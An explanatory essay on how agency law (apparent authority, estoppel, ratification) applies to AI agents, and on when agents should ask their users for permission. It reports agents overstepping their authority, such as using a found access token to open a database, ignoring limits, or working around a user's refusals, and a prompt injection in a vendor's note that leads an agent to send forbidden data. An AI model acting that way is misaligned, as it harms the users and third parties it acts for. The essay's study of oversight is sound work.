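Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority, the power to bind its principal, when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorised. But if the principal has given the outsider good reason to believe the agent is authorised, the principal is bound despite any limit the outsider doesn't know about.

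In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company had told its agent to hire singers only for recitals that record dealers later agreed to book. The agent promised one singer a tour without that condition. Judge Learned Hand upheld a verdict for the singer because agents who hire performers don't normally have such a limit, and she had no reason to suspect one. He reasoned that delegation would lose its purpose if outsiders had to keep checking with the principal.

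The same reasoning could make the team head pay for a hotel booking that exceeds her limit. Suppose her agent spends €2,220 on flights and bags, then books the hotel for €1,800. That brings the trip to €4,020, so the agent has no actual authority to make the booking. But the hotel receives an ordinary booking for four guests, sent from her work mailbox and paid for with the company card. It doesn't know that she set a limit, and even if it did, it wouldn't know what the flights cost.

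She could object that she never told the hotel anything, since she gave the agent access to her mailbox and card in private. But the Restatement allows a principal to convey authority through conduct, including by putting an agent in a position where outsiders would normally expect it to have that authority. Someone who lets an agent place orders from her mailbox with a working card has probably done this. The outcome is uncertain, because courts have rarely had to apply the rule to AI agents and Portuguese law might govern a booking in Lisbon.

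The hotel's belief that the agent had authority must also be reasonable. The hotel would have trouble defending that belief if the agent ordered forty rooms after writing that four people were coming. If the agent had mentioned in an earlier email that the team could spend at most €1,700 on the hotel, the hotel could not reasonably assume that the agent had authority to pay €1,800.

### Estoppel and the agent's warranty

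Sometimes the principal has done nothing to suggest that the agent has authority but is still partly to blame for an outsider's mistake. Under section 2.05, on *estoppel*, a person can be liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused the belief that someone was acting for them, or if they knew of the belief, knew that others might rely on it, and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must have justifiably relied on the belief and be worse off as a result.

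In *Hoddeson v. Koos Bros.*, a 1957 New Jersey case, a customer paid cash for furniture to a man posing as a salesman in the store. The store had never presented him as its salesman, so apparent authority did not apply, but the appeal court allowed a new trial in which the customer could argue that the store had carelessly let an impostor deal with customers on its premises. A company could face a similar argument if it leaves an abandoned AI agent connected to its official booking address and ignores reports that the agent is still placing orders.

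If none of these rules binds the principal, the outsider has a claim against a human agent. Under section 6.10, a person who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly warrants that they have the power to do so. If they lack that power, they must compensate the outsider for the loss, including the benefit the outsider expected from the contract, even if they made an honest mistake. The agent is not liable if the principal approves the contract afterwards, if the agent gave notice that they were not warranting their authority, or if the outsider knew the agent had no authority.

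### When the agent is software

Software can't be sued, so both of the claims against a human agent disappear:

| Authority for the deal | Is the principal bound? | If the agent is human | If the agent is software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Yes | Neither side has a claim for lack of authority | The same |
| Apparent only | Yes | The principal can claim the loss from the agent | The principal bears the loss, unless the supplier has to pay |
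| None, and no estoppel | No | The outsider can claim on the agent's warranty | The outsider bears the loss, unless the supplier has to pay |

The missing warranty matters most to outsiders. A hotel that kept rooms free for an unauthorised booking could claim only against the user or the supplier. This could give courts a reason to hold users to their agents' deals more readily, since the user at least chose the agent and set it to work.

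Some legal sources reach a similar result by treating the software as a tool. According to the Restatement's commentary, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as it would with any other instrument. On this view, the Lisbon booking is the team head's own act, as if she had filled in the form herself, and the hotel would not need to show what it believed about the agent's authority.

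The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, also supports holding users to automated deals. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms, and a program and a person can form one too. The team head therefore can't avoid being bound by the booking merely by showing that she never saw it.

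Section 14 does not settle whether an agent that ignored its instructions binds its user. It leaves the terms of the contract to other law and does not address limits on an electronic agent's authority. In their comments, the drafters describe the electronic agent as a tool and hold its user generally responsible for the results. But they had programs with preset responses in mind. They recognised that later programs might act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt.

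The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. This would rarely help the team head, because her agent, not an individual, made the mistake, and booking sites usually show the order for confirmation before completing it.

Ordinary contract law offers a narrower escape, since a party who knows that the other side has made a fundamental mistake often can't enforce the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange broke its contract by reversing the trades. To decide whether the seller knew of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known. That approach suits a program whose responses someone fixed in advance. It is harder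 to apply when a hotel uses a language model to accept bookings, because there may be no one who decided how the model should respond to a strange request.

A business can also be liable for false information from its software without being bound by a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not grant that fare after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

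The tribunal decided *Moffatt* on negligent misrepresentation, although commentators sometimes describe it as a case about an AI agent binding its principal. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because he had relied on what the chatbot told him. Reasonable care is a defence to negligent misrepresentation, but under apparent authority the airline might have had to honour the chatbot's promise however carefully it had tested the chatbot.

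The case also involved software acting for a company that dealt with a customer, whereas the Lisbon agent acts for a customer and deals with companies. The case shows that a business can't blame its chatbot as though it were someone else, but it gives a hotel little help in enforcing a booking that a guest's agent made without permission.

### The user's permission and the website's permission

A principal can let an agent use her account on a website, but she can't give permission on behalf of the website's owner. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for users. The following March, a federal district judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The judge thought the agent was probably entering the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

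On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It found that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court reached this finding because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

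Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The agent may keep shopping on Amazon for its users. Both decisions concern the temporary ban and don't settle the lawsuit.

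Even under this ruling, a user's permission may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that a company had violated federal hacking law when it kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. If the user is now the one who accesses the site, the user could be liable for doing so without the site's permission. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an AI agent can't violate hacking law but its user might.

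That risk is probably small for ordinary shopping. The court in *Power Ventures* also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal law. Amazon could still close the customer's account or cancel an order, no matter what the customer allowed the agent to do.

The risk could be greater if an agent behaves like the ones in Anthropic's disclosure. Suppose an agent finds an access token on a government website and uses it to open a database. If courts treat the user as the one who opened it, the user might be held responsible for something they neither asked for nor knew about. Federal hacking law requires intentional access, so many such users should not be liable under it, but the website's owner could still pursue them in other ways.

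### Which limits outsiders need to see

The team head can keep some of her limits private. The hotel doesn't need to know that her agent isn't allowed to move meetings, because that doesn't affect the hotel. But if she limits what the agent may buy or promise, and the other side can't see the limit, she may have to honour a deal that breaks it.

The limit must depend on facts that the other side can check. The hotel can't apply a €4,000 limit on the whole trip, because it doesn't know what the flights cost. It can apply "no more than €1,800 for the hotel". To protect herself, the principal would have to divide the total between the sellers in advance, and the agent could then no longer use money saved on flights to pay for a better hotel.

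A seller that knows a buyer's maximum may charge it. She could avoid revealing hers by telling the hotel that no booking is final until she confirms it in writing. The hotel could then not reasonably believe that the agent can commit her on its own. She would lose some of the convenience of delegating, and a hotel with few rooms left might prefer a guest who can book at once.

She could also give the figure only to the company that handles the payment. A card with a €1,800 limit would stop a larger charge without showing the hotel her budget. In AP2, the payment protocol described earlier, the Payment Mandate likewise goes to the companies that handle payment. But blocking a payment doesn't necessarily cancel the contract. If the hotel confirms the room now and charges for it on arrival, a declined card could leave her owing the money. A card limit protects her best when the seller takes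 payment before confirming the order.

A written notice must reach someone who can act on it. If a receptionist reads "bookings over €1,800 need my approval" in the special requests box, the hotel knows about the limit. It is less clear that the hotel has notice if only a booking program processes the form. AP2's Checkout Mandate avoids this problem for the products it covers by requiring the merchant's software to check the order against the user's conditions. Only merchants that support the protocol will run this check.

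Outsiders also need to be told when an agent's authority expires. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can continue after actual authority has ended, for as long as an outsider reasonably believes the agent still has actual authority. A hotel that has exchanged emails with the agent all week won't know that the agent's authority ended on Friday at 6 pm, so the team head should tell the hotel and cut off the agent's access to her mailbox and the card.

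Notice gives less protection against disclosure. She could tell the hotel not to accept passport scans from her agent, but if the agent sends them anyway, the hotel has the data, and no rule about who is bound can undo that. The agent therefore has to ask before sending such data, or have no access to it.

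## Asking before acting, and rules set in advance

An agent that doubts its authority can ask the principal. If she agrees, it has express authority for the act. English law may require an agent to ask when an instruction is obviously ambiguous and there is time to do so. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the principal overreached less. But asking interrupts her, and she may approve the act without thinking. She can avoid some interruptions with a *standing rule*, which sets "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for a class of actions.

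### Missing facts and missing permission

Before it asks, an agent should work out whether it lacks a fact or permission, because it may be able to find a fact by itself. If the Lisbon agent doesn't know which of two airports the team prefers, last year's bookings may show it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking. Let r be the chance that the records contain the fact, and s the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

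r × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain a fact the agent needs, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If the first two fail, the third has only a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact. At some point asking the principal becomes better than searching again. The agent can also ask early, carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the fact first.

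An agent can know every detail of a fare without knowing whether it is allowed to buy the ticket, because permission is harder to look up. Old emails might show that the team head has always accepted non-refundable fares, but not whether she would accept them for a conference that may be postponed.

A question that asks for both permission and information is hard to answer with a plain "yes". Pochampally gave the same reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action", to 227 questions that agents had asked during simulated tasks. When the agent had asked only for permission, it went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. It did so in 75% of cases when the question also asked for information, 65% when it offered alternatives and 33% when it was about timing. An agent that wants to ask "Shall I book the 7 am or the 10 am flight, and are non-refundable fares all right?" should split this into two questions.

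### A rule for when to ask

Software designers weighed the drawbacks of asking users long before AI agents existed. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used a meeting-scheduling program to illustrate how automation and direct control by the user can work together. As Wang and colleagues note, Horvitz advocated comparing expected costs and benefits to decide when a program should act and when it should involve the user.

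A simple version of this comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the principal would object to the act.
- L is the loss if she would object and the agent does it anyway.
- d is the chance that, when asked, she notices the problem and refuses.
- c is the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the principal pays c, and she still suffers the loss when she would have objected but misses the problem. The expected cost of asking is therefore c + (1 − d) × p × L. Asking is cheaper when

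d × p × L > c

This assumes that she never refuses something she actually wants.

Suppose the Lisbon agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the team head would object to buying the flights now, perhaps because the organisers may postpone the conference. If the fares are refundable, a mistake costs her about €40 of her time. If they aren't, it costs the full €2,080. All of the probabilities and costs here are invented:

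| | Refundable fares | Non-refundable fares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she would object (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if she would (L) | €40 | €2,080 |
| Chance she notices when asked (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Expected saving from asking (d × p × L) | €3.20 | €166.40 |
| Cost of asking (c) | €5 | €5 |
| Should the agent ask? | No | Yes |

The agent should ask about the non-refundable fares even if it is 99% sure that she would accept them, because asking still saves an expected €16.64.

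The rule compares only asking and going ahead, but a third option may be better than both. Suppose refundable fares cost €100 more, bringing the flights and hotel to €3,980, still under her limit. Buying them without asking has an expected cost of €104: the extra €100 plus a 10% chance of losing €40. Asking about the non-refundable fares has an expected cost of €46.60 if she notices problems 80% of the time, so the agent should ask. If she approves almost everything and notices problems only 5% of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to €202.60. Asking is still slightly better than buying the non-refundable fares without asking, but buying the refundable fares is much better than either.

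The value of p depends partly on the agent, because an agent that is bad at predicting what its principal wants is more likely to choose something she would reject. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that have failed at a task and must either act on their own diagnosis or ask a person. With the paper's figures, a robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, since its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, since its expected loss is then 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts. The break-even accuracy is 59%, but it rises to 82% if the loss from asking itself is a third as large.

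Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on what else the principal is doing. If she runs several agents at once, answering one delays her answers to the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately can be optimal in that situation. On 864 simulated workloads, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

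### Whether models ask at the right time

Models don't normally calculate any of this before they act. Pochampally's DelegationBench, published in October 2026, tests whether they nevertheless ask more often when p or L is higher. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios belong to 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in a pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times.

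The models responded most to whether the user had requested the action. When the request was removed from the instruction, their rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, depending on the model. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because more than half of the pairs compared also differed in some other way.

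It is harder to tell whether the models were right. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios. All three agreed on 79, split two to one on 70, and chose three different answers on seven. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action is to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 pm. Every model acted when the user had asked for the move and held back when the user had said only "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find". Most of the students would have let the agent move the meeting in both cases. Three students are too few to show what users in general want, but their disagreement suggests that p varies a lot between principals, so an agent needs to know the p of the principal it works for.

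A model can also agree with the students for the wrong reasons. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and signs of missing information. It matched the students' majority answer more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

The models then had to carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. They could still ask the user at any point, but every model did so less often than when it had judged the same scenarios:

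| | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The experiment doesn't establish why the model chose to ask for permission more often in the judging test than in the acting test. The judging test showed the model a proposed action and listed asking for permission as a possible answer, which may have prompted it to choose that answer. In the acting test, the model had to think of the action itself, and nobody mentioned permission. Real tasks are more like the acting test, so a model's answers about what it would do are poor evidence of how often it will check with its user.

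Models did much better when a written policy stated when to ask. Pochampally gave such policies to three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and they made the right choice 97.3–100% of the time. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. These were simple, artificial cases, and Qu and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignore an explicit limit during longer tasks. Even so, a principal who wants to be asked about non-refundable fares should say so rather than rely on the agent to realise that the question matters.

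### Approval fatigue

A well-timed question helps only if the principal considers it properly. People pay less attention as they answer more prompts, and this *approval fatigue* lowers d.

The largest test of how often people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's checker blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more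 prompts.

Testers refused only six dangerous commands that the checker had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. If testers had reviewed only the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed, they would have caught about 5% of them.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and some features of the study favoured the checker. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so a checker could recognise them from their text. An unauthorised act may look harmless, and the same product's checker missed many such acts in Yang and colleagues' tests. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the checker and the testers blocked in this experiment, and we would need those figures to compare their judgement fairly.

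Evidence from ordinary use is weaker but consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to plans because there are fewer of them and each affects the whole task.

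Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones are probably worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent.

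If reviewers' attention wears out, each question makes them less reliable on later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. This reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 requests and 20% after 65. In a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent, asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. The simulation shows how a system that asks more often can be less safe, but the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. The assumption that the reviewer catches everything at first is also optimistic, since real testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

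Better prompts can raise d. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

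Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this one, half of which broke the user's restrictions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 24.2% with a fuller prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain log of the same facts cut the rate to 32.5%. The remaining difference between the log and the fuller prompt could be due to chance. People took a median of 33.2 seconds to answer the fuller prompt, instead of 16.3, and approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

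In the decision rule, the better prompt raised d from 45% to 76% and roughly doubled the time part of c. For the non-refundable Lisbon fares, where the expected loss is €208, the higher d would save about €64, which easily justifies another €5 of the team head's time. For the refundable fares it would save about €1.20, so the longer prompt wouldn't be worth reading.

A company that relies on human approval can also measure d directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

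### Standing rules

Standing rules seem to avoid approval fatigue, because the principal decides once, before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The user's requests called for 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those requests. Examples include buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

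Some participants approved or denied each action. Others had an AI reviewer, which let eight actions run and referred ten to the user. The rest first wrote a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

People who wrote rules blocked overreach at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than people with the AI reviewer. The gap with the reviewer could be due to chance once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. More than half of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

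Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The rule-writers faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and they were asked about the other 199. They approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Participants who wrote rules said yes to 66.8% of these prompts, compared with 40.3% for those asked to approve every action, and it isn't clear why. Participants who felt strongly about a category may have chosen "never" and so received no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. That could explain the higher approval rate, but not why more overreach got through overall, since the total takes into account everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing the rules may also have made people feel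 protected. The study didn't test this, though participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

The comparison with the AI reviewer is also easy to misread, because the reviewer never blocked anything. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and users approved 46.1% of them. If the software had blocked everything the reviewer referred, none of the seven would have run, but three of the 11 requested actions would have failed too.

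Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the user's original request, so the study measures how often people let an agent do more than they asked. Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. A person who approves a lounge pass when the agent offers one has authorised it, and may be glad of it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Other approvals are harder to explain this way, such as when 17 of the 23 rule-writers who received the prompt let the agent read private messages it didn't need. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made people more relaxed about both kinds of request.

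The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but counting the time spent writing them, they saved only 13 seconds in total (129 instead of 142), a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would grow over many days, because people write the rules only once.

A standing rule works best when the principal would give the same answer in nearly every case it covers. "Never" would have been ideal for private information in this study, since none of the requested actions involved any. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, presumably because they couldn't know that in advance. "Spend money" is a harder category because it includes both the taxi the user asked for and the lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones based on the recipient or the amount, and a short countdown before reversible actions so the user can cancel them.

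Rules can also be too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules this broad.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a user's repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that learns rules from past approvals could therefore turn ten hurried clicks into a permanent "allow" rule. Yan would have the user confirm each suggested rule, which is safer but adds another prompt that a tired user may approve without reading.

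Even a well-chosen rule depends on software to recognise the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that used a language model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4%. The study with 113 participants avoided this problem by using categories that Yan had checked by hand.

A setting may also not do what its label suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the software sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had no in-app way to withdraw a session's access to a folder once it was granted. Research prototypes were often worse at letting users withdraw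 access. Of the 21 reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the user couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that only the file is off limits, or that the agent shouldn't use the password at all. The user can specify which in a standing rule, but not by pressing "deny".

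### How much to rely on approval

The three experiments give very different figures for how often people refuse a request that they have reason to question:

| | Questionable requests | Share refused with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, users approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic | 1 in a session | 13.6% |

People refused harmful requests least often in the study where those requests were rarest. Rarity may not be the reason, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and types of request. But nearly all of a real agent's requests are harmless, so the lowest refusal rate is a better guide than the others to what happens when prompts are frequent. Real users may do better than paid testers because they know their own projects and have something to lose.

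The evidence therefore supports asking for approval on a small number of serious decisions, with their consequences clearly explained, rather than relying on it as the main protection against everything an agent might do. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with its results, because a person who sets out to check one important change is likely to be more attentive than someone answering a fiftieth prompt. When L is very large, even a modest chance of noticing a mistake justifies asking for approval.

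When the agent asks also matters, because an early mistake is easier to fix before later steps depend on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) compared asking for confirmation only at the end of a task with asking at intermediate points chosen to minimise the expected time for finding and repairing mistakes. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate points, and participants finished 13.54% faster with them.

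For the Lisbon trip, the best time for the agent to ask is after it has found flights and a hotel but before it has paid for either. It can then send the team head one message about the fares, the passport details and the clash with her meeting. Standing rules can cover much of the rest. She might allow refundable bookings within the €4,000, and forbid the agent to move meetings or to send passport scans to anyone but the hotel.

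## Ratification: approving an act after it is done

A principal who learns afterwards that her agent exceeded its authority can still approve the act. In agency law, this approval is called *ratification*, and it makes the act count as if she had authorised it beforehand. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that this can be useful even when nobody is likely to challenge the act, because it removes doubt about whether the agent had authority.

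### The conditions for ratification

Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify an act by stating her approval or by conduct that reasonably implies it. Her approval is retroactive (section 4.02). The agent must have acted, or claimed to act, on her behalf (section 4.03), and she must have legal capacity when she approves (section 4.04).

A principal can ratify an act by taking its benefit. In *Dempsey v. Chambers*, an 1891 Massachusetts case, a man delivered coal for a dealer without the dealer's authority and broke a window at the customer's building. The dealer learned of the delivery and the broken window, then billed the customer for the coal. The court held that he had ratified the delivery and so was liable for the window too. Under a similar rule for contracts in section 4.07, a principal must ratify the whole of a single transaction or none of it.

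The principal must also know the material facts (section 4.06). In *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, a 1979 Connecticut case, Walter Stefanovicz leased a property to Anthony Botticello with an option to buy it. Walter owned only half of the property. His wife Mary owned the other half and refused to accept the agreement, and the court held that she had not ratified it. According to Casebriefs' *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, even a principal who has received benefits from a deal does not ratify it without full knowledge of the material circumstances.

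Section 4.06 protects only principals who don't realise that they lack these facts. Someone who knows she hasn't seen the price and approves anyway takes the risk. A principal who didn't know she was missing facts may be able to withdraw her approval when she learns them. California's code allows this when she had "imperfect knowledge of the material facts", as quoted in *Section 2314 Ratification Rescinded*.

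Because ratification is retroactive, it can be unfair to the other party. DeMott compares the principal's position to holding an option, since the principal can watch the market and approve the deal only if it still suits her. Section 4.05 limits this by barring ratification once the other party has withdrawn, or once circumstances have changed so much that binding that party would be unfair. In English law, the principal can ratify even after the other party tries to withdraw. German law lets the other party demand an answer, and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. If the principal only appears to ratify and someone relies on that to their detriment, section 4.08 may prevent her from denying that she ratified.

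Ratification normally releases the agent from the principal's claims too, unless she ratifies to avoid a loss. In an example from the Restatement, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without giving up her claim against the agent.

### The €4,020 trip

Suppose the Lisbon agent books the flights and hotel, then buys four checked bags in one order for €140. The total is €4,020, which is €20 over the limit. The agent reports only "All booked", and the team flies to Lisbon with its bags.

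The flights and hotel need no ratification, because the team head authorised them. Using them doesn't show that she approved the bag order, since she would have used them anyway. Checking in the bags is better evidence, but she didn't know that the order had exceeded her limit. She had set that limit, so she could reasonably take "All booked" to mean that the agent had kept to it. She has therefore probably not ratified the bag order. Chest of Books' *Sec 985 What Amounts To Ratification*, an extract from a treatise on contracts, gives a similar example. A company that pays an employee's wages does not ratify a promise to pay the employee's rent if it didn't know of the promise.

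A court might decide that €20 is too little to be material. That is plausible if the limit was a rough guide, but not if her employer rejects every claim above €4,000. It would also matter if she had seen the €140 charge but not added up the costs, because she might then have taken the risk of not knowing the total.

Suppose the report reads "All booked for €4,020, €20 over your limit because of four checked bags." If she says nothing and the team uses the bags, she has probably ratified the order. She can't approve three bags and reject the fourth, because the agent bought them together. But if the airline won't refund the bags, using them may show only that she didn't want to waste €140, and she would keep any claim she had against a human agent. If the agent sends the report while she can still cancel the bags, what she does next is better evidence of what she wants.

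The airline could probably hold her to the order under the rules on apparent authority, even if she didn't ratify it. Ratification matters more for any claim she might bring against the agent's supplier and for what the agent may conclude about the next trip.

### Whether software's acts can be ratified

The Restatement defines an agent as a person, and a principal can ratify an act only if whoever did it acted, or claimed to act, as an agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company sent unlawful advertising by text message. The court held that five defendants could not have ratified the message, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. If software can't be an agent, then by similar reasoning it might be impossible to ratify what it does.

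The law firm Venable says in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that US courts have not settled the question, but it warns companies that they may be bound by an AI agent's unauthorised act if they accept it or leave it unchallenged. The law firm ZwillGen reports that, in the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit called the shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". But that decision concerned hacking law, and the court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

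If the agent is only a tool, the bag order is the team head's own act, so there is nothing to ratify. The airline still gets paid, but she loses the protection of the knowledge requirement. She would have to argue that the order was a mistake, which is hard when the airline had no reason to suspect one.

In *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, Patel (2026) thinks ratification might apply under Indian law, for example if an AI agent buys shares without permission and the user knowingly keeps the profit. Patel also warns that a company relying on later approval won't know whether a transaction binds it until the principal decides. Whatever courts conclude, the conditions for ratification help software designers specify what a user must know before a program treats her approval as permission.

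### What "fine" can mean

Suppose the team head reads the full report and replies "fine". She may only be accepting the result, because cancelling a bag would take more time than €20 is worth. She may be approving the act, because she thinks the agent was right to buy the bags. Or she may be authorising the agent to go slightly over her limit on future trips.

Someone can accept money without approving the act that led to it. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that by taking this money, the client had ratified the settlement. The appeals court held that it was not clear he had, partly because nothing he signed for the fund indicated that taking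 its money would ratify the settlement.

Approving an act also doesn't authorise similar ones. When the team head approves the bags, she knows what they cost and why the agent bought them, but she would have to authorise future overspending without knowing the amount or the reason.

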